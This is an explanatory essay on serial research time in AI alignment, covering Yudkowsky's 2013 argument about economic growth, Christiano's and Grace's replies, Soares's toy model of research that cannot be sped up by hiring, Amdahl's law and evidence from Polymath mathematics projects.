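# Serial research time and deadlines: why steady progress in AI alignment can end in success or failure with little in between

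## What serial research time is and where the argument comes from

Serial research time is the calendar time that a piece of research takes because each step depends on the results of the one before. Extra researchers can shorten many projects, but they cannot shorten this part. Some writers on AI safety worry that the research needed to keep very capable AI systems safe may contain a long series of such steps, and that developers may build those systems before the series is finished. A field that started a few years too late would then fail, however much money and talent it had at the end.

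Alignment is the work of getting AI systems to pursue the aims that people intend for them, while capabilities research makes AI systems more powerful. Similarly, training makes a builder quicker and more skilful, but it doesn't determine whether he follows the client's plans or builds a house he likes better. In practice the two kinds of research overlap, because a system that ignores its instructions is also a poor product. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher then at OpenAI, distinguished them by their effects in an interview that Wiblin and Harris (2019) published as *Paul Christiano on whether we should leave a helpful message*. He said that some work mainly changes when AI systems become able to do things, while alignment work mainly changes the direction in which development goes.

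### Units, deadlines and payoffs

A person-year is the work one person does in a year. It measures total effort, not elapsed time, so twelve clerks who count a warehouse's stock in a month do one person-year of work. Counting stock is parallelizable work, which people can divide up and do at the same time. Serial work has steps that people must do one after another. For example, if a detective can learn each witness's name only from the previous witness, fifty more detectives would barely speed up the search. Most projects mix the two kinds of work. A project's minimum completion time is the calendar time it needs however many people join. A concrete floor, for instance, has to cure before it can carry weight, whether three people poured it or thirty.

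In this argument, the deadline is the date when AI arrives that is capable enough to cause catastrophe if misaligned. Alignment results after that date are too late. Slack is the deadline minus the date when researchers finish the work they need. For example, someone who reaches a ferry ten minutes before it sails has ten minutes of slack. If they arrive after it sails, their slack is negative and they miss the ferry, whether they are a minute late or an hour late.

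A payoff of this kind is lumpy, meaning that it stays flat over a range of effort or time and then jumps. A bridge, for example, carries no traffic until it reaches the far bank. The threshold is the amount of progress that separates failure from success, in this case a finished bridge. Marginal value is the change in the chance of success from one more researcher, person-year or calendar year. An extra girder has no marginal value if the builders know they will run out of steel halfway across, but it makes the difference between failure and success if they are one girder short.

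### The premises

With these terms the argument runs as follows.

1. Some of the alignment results that a good outcome needs are serial work.
2. Those results therefore have a minimum completion time, which extra researchers cannot reduce.
3. Capable AI will arrive on some date, and that date is a deadline for the results.
4. Missing the deadline means failure, and a near miss fails as fully as a wide one.
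5. So an early start, or more calendar time before the deadline, can matter more than the total amount of effort.

Premise 2 follows from premise 1 more or less by definition, but it doesn't establish the conclusion by itself, since even a six-week chain of steps has a minimum completion time. The conclusion also requires the chain to be long compared with the years that remain, and most of the disagreement is about that length. The word "can" in the conclusion matters because a project reaches its minimum completion time only if enough people are working on the parallelizable parts. In a badly understaffed field, more effort still brings the finishing date forward.

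Premises 3 and 4 imply that nobody waits, which Christiano doubted. In Wiblin and Harris's interview, he put the chance of a good outcome above one in three even if researchers had no sound theory of alignment and improvised fixes failed. That outcome would require people to recognise the danger and hold back deployment until they could deal with it. If he is right, the deadline depends partly on how badly alignment research is going, and a late result can still be useful.

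### The 2013 statement

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013) was the first to state the argument clearly, in *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?*, which asked whether a world whose economy grew at 1 percent a year would be safer than one that grew at 4 percent. Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI, used "Friendly AI" (FAI) for AI whose goals are good for humanity and "unfriendly AI" for all other AI. He had grown up thinking of economic growth as a very large part of human welfare, and he still thought so as a first approximation, but he also expected the future to depend on a race between the two kinds of AI.

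He thought the most likely reason for losing that race was the depth of serial research needed for a theory of stable self-improvement, which would explain how an AI could redesign itself many times and keep its original goals. Getting the right goals into the system was his second-biggest worry. Friendly AI seemed to him more mathematical and more dependent on insight, whereas people building unfriendly AI could cobble together many separate pieces and use computing power to make up for weak understanding. Work on unfriendly AI would therefore be easier to divide among many people. A richer world puts more people and computers on both projects, but the unfriendly one benefits more. Slower growth, he wrote, "lengthens the deadline", and he would have preferred a world where unfriendly AI arrives by default in 2055 to one where it arrives in 2035.

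His practical question was whether a conscientious person should take or pass up chances to promote growth that came their way. He was not proposing that anyone sabotage the economy. He expected deliberate attempts to slow growth to achieve very little, and he thought many of them were risky.

The post offers no measurements. Its claim about which research divides well is an impression, and several commenters challenged it. Vaniver suspected a general bias towards seeing one's own work as serial and other people's as easy to share out. The test Vaniver proposed was to consider whether you would rather have two copies of yourself for six months or one for a year, then ask the same about someone in another field and see whether you can explain any difference. jimrandomh thought that chip-making was nearer to its serial limit than safety research, because so much money had gone into it that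 adding more no longer helped. owencb pointed out that institutions such as peer review already let many people share work that looks naturally serial. Yudkowsky still held that safety depended mostly on serial depth and unsafe AI mostly on "cumulative parallel volume of research".

### Too many steps?

Christiano made a broader objection in the same comments. He split the argument about growth into five claims, said he could not see how to defend a probability above one half for any of them, and put the probability of all five being true below 1 percent. (Five independent claims at exactly one half would give about 3 percent.) Yudkowsky replied with his own odds.

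| Claim in Christiano's list | Yudkowsky's odds |
|---|---|
| Future welfare depends above all on whether people get friendly or unfriendly AI | 5:1 or 10:1 in favour |
| This will happen quite soon, and relevant work is under way | None; he did not see why it mattered |
| The outcome depends mainly on having a theory of goal stability | Taken together with the next claim |
| Compared with unfriendly AI, the main difficulty of that theory is its serial depth | 2:1 to 4:1 in favour, for both claims together |
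| A 1 percent boost to the economy this year noticeably changes how parallel AI work is | 10:1 in favour, or better |

Multiplying these odds gives a probability between about one half and three quarters. Yudkowsky did not do this calculation or regard the steps as independent, but it shows how much the two men disagreed. They also disagreed about method. Yudkowsky complained of an "unpacking fallacy", in which anyone can make a moon landing look impossible by listing everything that supposedly has to happen first, including things that turn out to be unnecessary, and leaving out other routes to the moon. Christiano replied that most events that did happen were unlikely beforehand, and that he was denying one specific causal story, which can fail in many ways.

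Christiano also thought the effect was too small to matter. He guessed that even if Yudkowsky's whole story were true, one year of 1 percent higher productivity might make the future 0.002 percent worse. After allowing for how unlikely the story was, he put the figure at 0.00002 percent, and he expected growth's effect on the risk of war alone to be much larger. His general case for growth was that it speeds up what people are trying to do, such as education, science and better government, more than it speeds up wars and accidents, so fewer wars and accidents happen before any given level of technology is reached. Yudkowsky answered that he was asking only about the sign of the effect, and wanted one concrete story in which growth helps. Christiano offered a few, including one in which a better-educated person rightly decides to delay switching on a dangerous system. Yudkowsky replied that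 faster growth brings this person to the decision sooner, at the same level of technology but after fewer years of serial thought.

Much of this dispute does not affect the five premises above. The last claim in the table is only about economic growth, and someone who cares about when to start alignment research can drop it. That leaves the combined claim about theory and serial depth. Yudkowsky, its leading advocate, called it the main weak point and gave it odds of 2:1 to 4:1, which leaves a 20 to 33 percent chance that it is false. Christiano questioned the same claim. He wrote that there are many models of how people come to solve the important problems in AI, and that in most of them the complaint about parallel work does not apply. If dam safety depends on understanding a dam before anyone builds it, it would be odd to conclude that having more people work on the dam means less understanding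 by the time it is built.

### More hands or faster hands

Katja Grace, another writer on AI risk, replied to Yudkowsky in a separate post. She accepted his argument except for the direction of the effect, and concluded that economic growth helps the projects that are hard to divide among people. When the economy grows without much population growth, she argued, each person gets more done in a lifetime. The number of AI researchers at any moment need not change much, but each of them has in effect worked for longer before a beginner takes over and has to learn the field from scratch. One person can then do in sequence what several people would have done in parallel. Robotic cars and better coffee lids, for example, both give a researcher more hours in the day, so growth is more like slowing time down than speeding it up.

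Yudkowsky assumed that a wealthier world will, other things equal, have more AI researchers, while Grace assumed it will have about as many, each of them more productive. Both effects are surely real, but neither writer measured them. Grace acknowledged that her argument could fail if growth sped up much of what people do without speeding up thinking and preparation, though she did not find it obvious that this would happen. It seems at least possible for work that depends on insight, because saving an hour on the commute doesn't reliably add an hour of progress.

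Christiano's 2019 interview bears on the same distinction, but only indirectly. Robert Wiblin asked him whether one should be pleased if all of AI, safety and capabilities together, went 20 percent faster. Christiano answered that it did not matter much from an alignment perspective. He said everything would happen sooner, with side effects that are hard to classify as good or bad, and that the overall effect was roughly neutral (Wiblin and Harris). He did not discuss in that exchange how well either kind of work divides, though people have cited the interview as a rejection of the claim that safety research divides less well than capabilities research.

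Whether Christiano's answer conflicts with Yudkowsky's depends on what going 20 percent faster means. If every step of both projects takes less time, including the serial steps, whichever project was going to finish first still does, so neither gains an advantage, almost by definition. If both projects instead get 20 percent more people, the one whose work is easier to divide among them gains an advantage. Wiblin's wording fits the first reading better, so the interview is weak evidence that Christiano rejected the claim. A little later, Christiano considered a field with twice as many people in machine learning, half of them concerned about the long term. He liked the trade but said its main drawback would be "less time to think about the alignment problem", which is close to the worry about serial time.

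### The absolute claim and the relative claim

Yudkowsky's post contains two claims that are easy to confuse. The absolute claim is that alignment research has a serial part long enough to fill much of the time before the deadline. The relative claim is that this serial part is longer than the one in capabilities research. Either can be true without the other. Alignment might need twenty years of serial work while capabilities research needs thirty, or two years while capabilities research needs one.

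Some invented numbers illustrate each claim. Suppose alignment needs 15 years of serial work and then 100 person-years of parallelizable work. Ten researchers finish the parallelizable part in 10 years, so alignment is done in year 25. Suppose also that 100 capabilities researchers produce capable AI in year 30. In one version, capabilities research needs 10 years of serial work and then 2,000 person-years of parallelizable work; in the other, it needs 15 years and then 1,500 person-years.

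| Change to both fields | Alignment finished | Capable AI, if its serial part is 10 years | Capable AI, if its serial part is 15 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Year 25 | Year 30 | Year 30 |
| Twice as many researchers | Year 20 | Year 20 | Year 22.5 |
| Three times as many researchers | Year 18.3 | Year 16.7 | Year 20 |
| Every step takes place 20 percent faster | Year 20.8 | Year 25 | Year 25 |

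The absolute claim is equally true in every row, since alignment always has 15 serial years. Yet tripling both workforces turns success into failure when capabilities research has the shorter serial part, but not when the two serial parts are equal. The conclusion about economic growth therefore depends on the relative claim, as does any warning against drawing more people into AI generally. In the case shown in the bottom row, Christiano's "wash" is right whatever the serial parts are.

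The conclusion about starting early requires fewer assumptions, because it doesn't depend on comparing the two fields. If alignment researchers in this example began 16 years late, they could not finish before year 31 however many colleagues they had, and capable AI would arrive in year 30 in both versions. Postponing the deadline by a few years also helps a serial project, regardless of how serial capabilities research is, as long as alignment work continues in the meantime. Nate Soares's 2022 toy model and Toby Ord's 2014 article on the timing of work against existential risk both belong to this part of the debate, which relies on the absolute claim. Yudkowsky gave no figure for the length of the serial part, but he said that even 80 years would not make him relax and that he saw no obvious threshold in the number of years.

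Calendar time can also matter for reasons unrelated to serial work. Wei Dai, another commenter on the 2013 post, also used toy numbers. He imagined that unsafe AI takes 1,000 units of work and safe AI 2,000, and that the world puts in 10 units a year on the unsafe kind and 1 on the safe kind. With no growth, unsafe AI is 100 years away; with both efforts growing at 5 percent a year, Dai estimated about 35. Safety researchers have done 100 units of work by then in either case, but growth removes about 65 years in which something might have changed the ratio between the two efforts. Yudkowsky added that the best hope of such a change was a social movement, effective altruism and related movements, that was growing faster than the economy. A commenter named owencb replied that the movement's growth presumably depends on the economy's as well, probably by less than one for one, and that he did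 not know how anyone could measure it.

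## Why adding researchers may not shorten the work

In 2022 Nate Soares, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, illustrated the argument about serial time with a toy model in which aligning a very capable AI takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 can be split into pieces of 5 years each, so 180 people could finish them in 5 years. The other 100 form four pieces that each take 25 serial years. Soares made the numbers up and said his real picture of the research was more complicated.

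The four long pieces run in parallel. In sequence they would take a century, which would not fit Soares's example of research that succeeds if capable AI is 26 years away and fails if something brings it two years closer. Each long piece contains 25 person-years of work and lasts 25 years, so it occupies one person at a time.

Many people can observe the behaviour of AI systems at the same time, and Soares could imagine large numbers of researchers studying the first artificial mind this way. He thought that developing a theoretical understanding of minds, and finding the right concepts for thinking about them, would be much more serial. Much of the alignment work of the time seemed to him to lie somewhere in between.

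### Where extra effort stops helping

N researchers do N person-years of work in a year, so 1,000 person-years take them at least 1,000/N years. The long pieces take 25 years whatever N is. The project ends when both the total and the long pieces are complete, which gives a completion time of roughly

T = max(25, 1,000/N) years.

| Researchers (toy numbers) | Years to do 1,000 person-years | Years for the long pieces | Completion time |
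|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 25 | 100 years |
| 20 | 50 | 25 | 50 years |
| 40 | 25 | 25 | 25 years |
| 400 | 2.5 | 25 | 25 years |

With up to 40 researchers, the finish date depends on total effort, so doubling the number of researchers halves the time. Beyond 40, adding more does not shorten the work, and only an earlier start or a later deadline makes it easier to finish in time.

This formula is arithmetic on Soares's numbers and ignores the sizes of the pieces. With 40 people the pieces happen to fit exactly, because four people each take one long piece and the other 36 each do five short ones. With 30 people the formula gives 33.3 years, but the work takes 35 if nobody hands over a half-finished piece. With 400 people, 180 finish the short pieces in year 5, four work on the long ones until year 25, and the other 216 have nothing to do.

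The limit of 40 people applies only if everyone's work counts. Soares thought it more realistic that the 900 person-years of useful research would take 1,800 people 10 years, with a tenth of them doing the job correctly half the time. That is 18,000 person-years of employment, or 20 for each useful one. At that rate, a field needs 720 people to do the work of 36, so hiring stops helping at more than 700 people rather than 40. Alignment research may therefore not have reached its useful limit long ago, as the smaller figure might suggest, but the work would still take at least 25 years.

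He made no such allowance for the long pieces, where wasted time would do more damage. If someone spends the first ten years of a long piece on a mistaken idea and then starts again, the piece takes 35 years instead of 25, and adding colleagues later can't recover the lost time. The only protection is to have other people attempt the same piece from the beginning, which is one reason to have more than four people on the serial work.

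### The longest chain of tasks

Project planners would call the 25 years the length of the critical path. In the late 1950s, Morgan Walker of the chemical company DuPont and James Kelley of the computer maker Remington Rand developed a method for scheduling large projects. The planner lists every task, how long it takes and which tasks must come before it, then adds up the times along each chain of dependent tasks. The longest chain is the critical path, and its length is the shortest time in which the project can be finished.

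A task off the critical path can start late without delaying the project. In Soares's model, 180 people could leave the short pieces until year 20 and still finish at the same time as everyone else. The four long pieces take 25 years each, so none of them can start late, and shortening only one to 15 years would not finish the project sooner. If researchers could cut all four to 15 years, the total would fall to 960 person-years, and 64 people could finish it in 15 years. So in this model, helping the four people doing the serial work can be worth more than adding any number of colleagues.

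This advice assumes that someone knows which four people they are. Builders know in advance that the roof comes after the walls, but researchers often discover only afterwards which line of work everything else depended on. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the four necessary lines of research are among 40 that look equally promising. The field then has to staff all 40 from the start, the total rises to 1,900 person-years, and 76 researchers rather than 40 can usefully take part. The minimum time stays the same, but extra people are more useful than Soares's formula suggests when researchers don't know the critical path.

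### Work that has to wait for other work

The formula also assumes that nobody doing a short piece needs the results of a long one. That may be wrong for alignment. If researchers first have to work out what a safe design would even look like, and can share out the engineering only after that, the times add up. Amdahl's law describes this arrangement. Gene Amdahl, a computer designer, argued in 1967 that computers with many processors would disappoint people, because housekeeping operations that had to run in sequence would by themselves limit such a machine to five to seven times the speed of a single processor. If s is the share of one worker's time that goes on work nobody can divide, then N workers finish faster by a factor of

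1 / (s + (1 − s)/N).

Suppose one person needs 100 hours to make a cookbook, 10 to choose the recipes and 90 to test them. Only the testing can be shared, so s is 0.1. Ten people need 10 hours to choose the recipes and 9 to test them, so they finish 5.3 times as fast as one person. Ninety people need 11 hours in all, which is 9.1 times as fast. However many people join, the work still takes at least 10 hours, so they can't finish more than 10 times as fast as one person.

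Suppose that in Soares's model the short pieces can begin only when the long ones are complete. Forty researchers then finish in year 50 instead of year 25, because they need five rounds of short pieces after the first 25 years. Four hundred finish in year 30. Multiplying the workforce by ten now saves 20 years, though it made no difference when all the pieces ran side by side. Whether a much larger effort helps therefore depends on whether the other work must wait for the serial work, as well as on how long the serial work takes. If the serial work comes first, more people can shorten the stage that follows, but not below the time one person needs to finish a single short piece.

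Amdahl's law tends to understate how useful extra processors are, because people who buy a bigger computer usually give it a bigger job. If the divisible part of the job grows while the serial part doesn't, the extra processors stay busy. This is less reassuring for alignment, because researchers need a particular set of results by the deadline, whatever else a larger field finds in the meantime.

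### Diminishing returns without a minimum

Extra researchers can be inefficient without ever being useless. Economists who study growth usually assume that research works like this. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, writes a standard version as

speed of progress = δ × R^λ × A^(1−β),

where R is the amount of research effort, A is the level of technology, δ is a constant, and β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as technology advances. The exponent λ lies between 0 and 1. Jones (2004), in *Growth and Ideas*, uses the simplest case, in which λ is 1 and twice as many researchers have twice as many new ideas. If λ is below 1, twice as many researchers make less than twice as much progress. Economists call this stepping on toes, because people working at the same time partly repeat one another's work. Two teams could even write the same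 paper, and since everyone can use the first copy of an idea, the second is worth almost nothing, as Trammell (2026) points out in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*.

If the number of researchers is constant, the equation implies that N researchers reach a given level of technology in T₁/N^λ years, where T₁ is the number of years one researcher would need. The value of β affects T₁ but not the speedup from adding people. Suppose that λ is 0.5 and one person would need 1,000 years. Then N people need 1,000/√N years, and we can calculate how many people it takes to meet a known deadline.

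| Years until the deadline | Researchers needed if λ = 0.5 (toy numbers) | Researchers needed in Soares's model |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 10 |
| 50 | 400 | 20 |
| 25 | 1,600 | 40 |
| 24 | About 1,740 | No number is enough |
| 10 | 10,000 | No number is enough |
| 1 | 1,000,000 | No number is enough |

If λ is 0.5, a project that loses one year out of 25 can make up for it by hiring 8.5 percent more people. That may be expensive, but money can solve the problem. In Soares's model, losing that year makes the project fail. The staffing needed rises steeply as deadlines shorten, since halving the time always takes four times as many people and twice as many person-years.

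For the longer deadlines, the λ model requires far more researchers than Soares's does. It needs 1,600 to finish in 25 years where his needs 40, because most of their 40,000 person-years go to duplicating work that one person working alone would do only once. So evidence that research is hard to divide among people is not by itself evidence that it has a minimum completion time. Somebody could believe that ten alignment researchers achieve only three times as much as one, and still think that enough of them could meet any deadline.

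The exponent of one half is illustrative rather than measured. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) uses the same figure as an illustration for computing power instead of people, so that a laboratory with four times the computing power for research works twice as fast. The bottom row of the table is not a literal prediction, because a formula that describes doublings of an ordinary workforce reasonably well may fail completely for a million people trying to do a thousand years of thinking in about a year. The two models can also both be true, one for small fields and the other for large ones. For example, if λ is 0.5 and the longest chain takes 25 years, adding people shortens the work until there are 1,600 of them and has no effect after that.

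### Why a sequence is not enough

The equation above implies no minimum time for the work, even though each advance builds on the level of technology that earlier advances reached. This seems odd at first because we naturally assume that steps which must happen in order must also take a certain amount of time.

More people can speed up a search even when each step depends on the one before. In a treasure hunt where each clue leads to the next, nobody can skip a clue, but a hundred people who spread out and shout when they find one will finish far sooner than one person. Research could work the same way. Suppose a result requires five discoveries in a fixed order, and a single researcher takes 10 years on average to make each. Suppose also that success is a matter of luck, equally likely in every month of searching however long the search has lasted. If N people search independently and share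 each discovery at once, the expected time for each stage falls to 10/N years. All five discoveries then take one person 50 years on average, ten people 5 years, and a thousand people 18 days.

Computer scientists have studied this kind of search because some programs rely on luck. A Las Vegas algorithm is a program whose answers are always correct but whose running time is random, and one way to speed it up is to start many copies with different random choices and stop when the first succeeds. Truchet, Richoux and Codognet (2012), in *Prediction of Parallel Speed-ups for Las Vegas Algorithms*, worked out how much this helps. If no copy can succeed before time x₀, and each has a constant chance r of succeeding in each unit of time after that, then N copies take on average

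x₀ + 1/(N × r).

When x₀ is zero, N copies are N times as fast as one. In one of their examples, x₀ is 100 steps and r is one in a thousand. One copy then takes 1,100 steps on average, ten copies take 200, and a hundred take 110. The average can't fall below 100 steps however many copies run, so the speedup can't exceed a factor of 11. Truchet and colleagues fitted formulas of this kind to three standard puzzles and tested them on real machines. The predictions matched the measured speedups very well with up to 100 processor cores, and were off by about 20 percent with up to 256.

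More generally, as the number of independent searchers grows, the expected time falls towards the shortest time in which any one of them could succeed, which may be zero. The speedup need not be proportional to the number of searchers. *Using Sequential Runtime Distributions for the Parallel Speedup Prediction* (2024) notes that the only case in which researchers have proved N copies to be N times as fast is a search that is pure luck from the very start. It describes the speedup as bounded for two other patterns, including the lognormal distribution, where most runs are fairly short and a few are extremely long. "Bounded" is slightly too strong for a lognormal search that can succeed at any moment, because the average time keeps falling towards zero, even though each extra searcher helps less than the one before.

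There is a minimum time that adding researchers cannot reduce only if the stages include work that nobody can speed up. In the example with five discoveries, suppose that 4 of the 10 years in each stage go to work every researcher has to do, such as mastering the previous discovery and working through its consequences, and that the other 6 depend on luck. One person needs 50 years, ten people need 23, and a hundred need 20.3, but no number of researchers can finish in less than 20. If luck plays no part and every discovery takes exactly 10 years of study, a thousand people need 50 years, the same as one.

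The argument for serial time therefore requires individual stages to be slow even for a researcher who goes straight to the right answer. It isn't enough that later results depend on earlier ones, since that is true of almost all research. The treasure hunt also assumes that searchers spread out, which researchers in real fields often fail to do. Those who trained under the same supervisors and read the same papers tend to look in the same places. If a hundred people pursue only ten distinct ideas, they may finish no sooner than ten people would. But this is a problem of organization, which a funder can help address by deliberately backing unfashionable approaches.

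### What could make a stage slow

Adding researchers may not shorten the work if one person has to understand the whole problem. Soares found it hard to imagine Einstein's general relativity, or Alexander Grothendieck's rebuilding of algebraic geometry, without somebody withdrawing for several years to rework the concepts. Ten people who each understand a tenth of a theory may not notice that two of its parts contradict each other. Money can help to a limited extent by freeing the main researcher from teaching, administration and grant applications, and assistants can check calculations. If other duties take up half of the researcher's week, removing them could halve the calendar time, but this large gain can happen only once.

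This possibility also raises doubts about the λ model, which treats researchers as interchangeable. Tadepalli objects that such a model implausibly implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. If a stage needs someone of rare ability, ordinary recruits can't replace that person, but recruiting more people makes it more likely that one of them is exceptional. Jones quotes William Petty, who remarked in 1682 that an ingenious and curious person is more likely to turn up among 4 million people than among 400. Soares's 25 years may therefore depend on the size of the field after all, since a field of 400 is more likely than a field of 40 to include someone who needs only 15. But shortening the whole project would require such a person for each of the four long pieces.

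Training a new generation could be even slower. Soares read the history of mathematics and physics as a series of fields that grew up around slightly mistaken concepts. He said newcomers learned enough technique from those concepts to see what was wrong, and were young enough to find a different approach. He gave analysis, metamathematics and quantum physics as examples, and doubted that a field that needed three such rounds could complete them in five years, whatever its size. He thought even 25 years would be fast. That would allow a little over eight years per round, roughly enough for a doctorate and a few years of independent work.

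Soares relied on his impressions to answer the historical question of whether fields need new people or only new ideas. If he is right about alignment, money can pay for more students but can't make them experienced by next year. Organizing the field differently might help more. A university could teach doubts about the current concepts along with the concepts, and several groups could develop rival concepts at the same time, so that newcomers have something to switch to. Mathematicians and physicists who move into the field in mid-career already have the technical skills and may not have absorbed the field's mistakes. All of these would shorten a round, but it would still take years.

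Money can most obviously reduce the time spent waiting for experiments, because a laboratory with more computers can run more experiments at once and often run each one faster. Without more computers, extra researchers may have to wait their turn to use the existing ones. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* describes a model in which an unlimited supply of AI researchers, with computing power held constant, speeds up progress in AI software by a factor of only about 30. At that limit, work that would take 60 years at today's pace would still take at least two years unless computing power increased.

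The height of the ceiling depends on whether researchers can make up for missing computing power by thinking harder. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) finds that they largely can in one model of AI research and hardly can in another. The second model includes the growing size of experiments at the frontier, so the answer depends on whether small experiments are a good guide to large ones. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats human labour, data and the computing power for training as possible limits of the same kind. All three works are about making AI more capable, and finding the right concepts for alignment may require far less equipment.

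However, money cannot safely remove every experimental delay. Some alignment researchers say they need to study more capable AI systems because today's do not yet have the properties that will matter. Spending money to build those systems sooner would shorten the wait but also bring the deadline closer.

Coordination can limit how quickly a project finishes even when no step is slow. Every new colleague needs explanations, attends meetings and produces results that other people have to read, which is part of what software managers call Brooks's law. Suppose that 1,000 person-years of perfectly divisible work take N people 1,000/N years, plus a tenth of a year for each person on the project. Forty people then need 29 years and a hundred need 20, which is the shortest possible time. Four hundred need 42.5 years because they spend most of their time keeping up with one another.

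Better organization can lower this minimum. If clearer divisions between tasks, good textbooks and shared software cut the coordination time each person adds to a quarter, the best team size in this example doubles to 200 and the completion time halves to 10 years. A funder who saw only that the 400 people were slower than the 100 might conclude that the research was serial and stop hiring, when the remedy was to reorganize.

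## Evidence on how far research can be divided

The evidence on how far research can be divided is indirect, because nobody can rerun a discovery such as general relativity with ten times as many physicists to see whether it comes sooner. A long wait for a result does little by itself to prove that the work had a minimum completion time. A search that depends on luck can also take decades, and more searchers would shorten it. Evidence for a minimum completion time has to show that extra people would not have produced the result sooner.

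### Slow discoveries

Soares's examples, general relativity and Grothendieck's algebraic geometry, don't meet that standard. They suggest that one person did the conceptual work over several years, but Soares named no larger group that tried to do it faster and failed. They are also famous, and a theory built from many people's small contributions is less likely to come to mind.

To support his point about new generations, Soares quoted Max Planck's remark that a new scientific truth triumphs because its opponents eventually die. Planck was describing how a truth wins acceptance, which can take much longer than finding it. An alignment result would be useful as soon as the people building AI systems applied it, even if most senior researchers still thought it was wrong. Someone who replied to another of Soares's posts estimated that demanding new fields take at least 30 to 40 years to mature,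 and could think of no group that had sped this up. They did not list any fields that readers could use to check the estimate.

Mathematical conjectures, statements that mathematicians suspect are true but haven't proved, provide a larger sample. Bergal's *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* describes how the research group AI Impacts collected conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia and recorded when mathematicians posed and resolved them. The group fitted a curve to the data using a standard statistical method that accounts for conjectures that are still open. On that curve, half of the conjectures are still open after 117 years. At that rate, mathematicians have about a 14 percent chance of resolving a conjecture within 25 years of posing it.

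Conjectures are solved slowly, with a half-life of 117 years, but the shape of the curve doesn't suggest a long minimum time. The curve is exponential, so an open conjecture has the same chance of being solved each year, however long it has been open. This pattern fits a treasure hunt better than a fixed period of study. However, a fixed delay of five or ten years at the start would hardly show on a curve with such a long half-life, and it could matter a great deal to someone with a deadline in 15 years.

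The data also don't show how much extra mathematicians help. The profession has grown enormously, but the number of open problems has grown too, so the number of people working on each may not have changed much. Old conjectures might therefore not have been solved faster in recent times even if extra people do help. Bergal warns that people may remember some old conjectures mainly because they were solved, and others because they were hard. The figures also predate the use of language models in mathematics. Scientific American has described at least two cases in which a model solved an open problem with little human help.

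### Sharing out a proof

In 2009 the mathematician Timothy Gowers invited anyone interested to help prove a theorem on his blog. He wanted to see whether many small contributions could replace long private work by a few people. The rules of this first Polymath project discouraged participants from working alone at length without discussing their progress, according to *Toward a Comparative Cognitive History* (2012). The researcher in Soares's account does almost the opposite, withdrawing for several years.

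The theorem concerns patterns in a many-dimensional version of tic-tac-toe. Mathematicians already had a difficult proof, and Gowers wanted a more elementary one. Within six weeks, dozens of participants had produced a convincing outline, though writing it up took about six months. *The "bounded gaps between primes" Polymath project* (Polymath, 2014), a retrospective by participants in the eighth project, describes this success and several failures. The fourth project looked for a faster way to find prime numbers and produced only a modest partial result. Others began with as much enthusiasm as the first, but their promising ideas met obstacles nobody could overcome, and people drifted away.

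Fewer people did most of the work than Gowers's word "massive" suggests. *A collaborative path to scientific discovery* (Gargiulo, Castaldo and colleagues, 2021) analysed every post in five projects, which had between 57 and 199 contributors each. In four of them, the most active tenth of contributors wrote about 80 percent of the posts. Terence Tao, who led the eighth project, thought it had perhaps a dozen or two active participants, although 199 people posted. The less active contributors also helped. The paper found that the number of posts grew faster than the number of contributors, and that a single comment from an occasional visitor sometimes sent the work in a new direction. However, posts are a poor measure of mathematical progress, and all five projects led to a peer-reviewed publication, so the sample can't explain why other projects stalled.

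The eighth project is the best example of a proof that divided well. In May 2013 news spread that Yitang Zhang had proved that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers differ by at most 70 million. The project set out to understand his argument and reduce that number. It soon split into five groups, which Tao compared to a factory production line. Three worked on estimates of how evenly the primes are spread and on combining those estimates. A fourth turned any improvement into a better value of a quantity called k, and the fifth used k to calculate a new maximum gap. For several weeks the groups produced improvements daily.

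The final paper was 163 pages long, but no participant had to absorb all of it during the research, so one person doesn't always need to hold a whole theory in mind. However, Zhang had already supplied the framework, and the participants could measure their progress with a single number. Emmanuel Kowalski, who checked the paper line by line, thought that a similar paper written without someone like Tao firmly guiding the work might contain serious errors (Polymath).

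A more recent project divided far more questions among its contributors. In *The Equational Theories Project*, Bolan, Breitner and colleagues (2025) took 4,694 simple algebraic laws and asked, for each ordered pair, whether every structure that obeys the first law must also obey the second. That made 22,028,942 questions. The project began in September 2024, and contributors answered the last question on 14 April 2025. They submitted their proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step, so the organizers didn't have to read millions of arguments from strangers.

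The organizers had chosen the problem because it suited this approach. Programs and standard techniques quickly answered the vast majority of the questions, but perhaps two dozen needed their own delicate constructions, and the hardest took several months. Its solution combined many of the techniques described elsewhere in the project's report. A related question, restricted to finite structures, and its mirror image remained open despite extensive efforts. If a project needs every answer, it can't finish until the hardest questions are solved, and solving twenty million easy ones quickly doesn't bring that date forward unless they yield methods for the hard ones.

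### When a sequence was not necessary

The work on prime gaps also shows that a sequence of dated results can be misleading. Zhang built on an earlier sieve, a technique for estimating how many numbers remain after removing those with unwanted divisors.

| Date | Maximum gap | What the new result relied on |
|---|---|---|
| May 2013 | 70,000,000 | Zhang combined the earlier sieve with a new estimate of how the primes are spread |
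| End of June 2013 | Below 7,000 | The Polymath groups refined each part of Zhang's argument |
| Later in summer 2013 | 4,680 | They found better ways to handle one of the three parts of his estimate |
| Late October 2013 | 700, soon corrected to 600 | James Maynard modified the earlier sieve and did without Zhang's estimate |
| May 2014 | 246 | The project, now including Maynard, improved his method and used more computing power |

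Not every result in this sequence was necessary for the next, so the chain of necessary steps was shorter than the dates alone might suggest. Maynard's argument depended on a sieve that existed before Zhang's paper. It did not need Zhang's new estimate, which was the hardest part of both Zhang's work and the project's. The 246 result depended mainly on Maynard's argument.

It is harder to know whether Maynard would have found his argument as soon without Zhang. He had tried similar ideas some months earlier, got stuck, and found a way past the obstacle when he returned to them. The excitement over Zhang's paper may have encouraged him to look again, even though his proof didn't use the difficult part of that paper. Tao had begun to reach similar conclusions independently, which suggests that this step didn't depend on Maynard alone.

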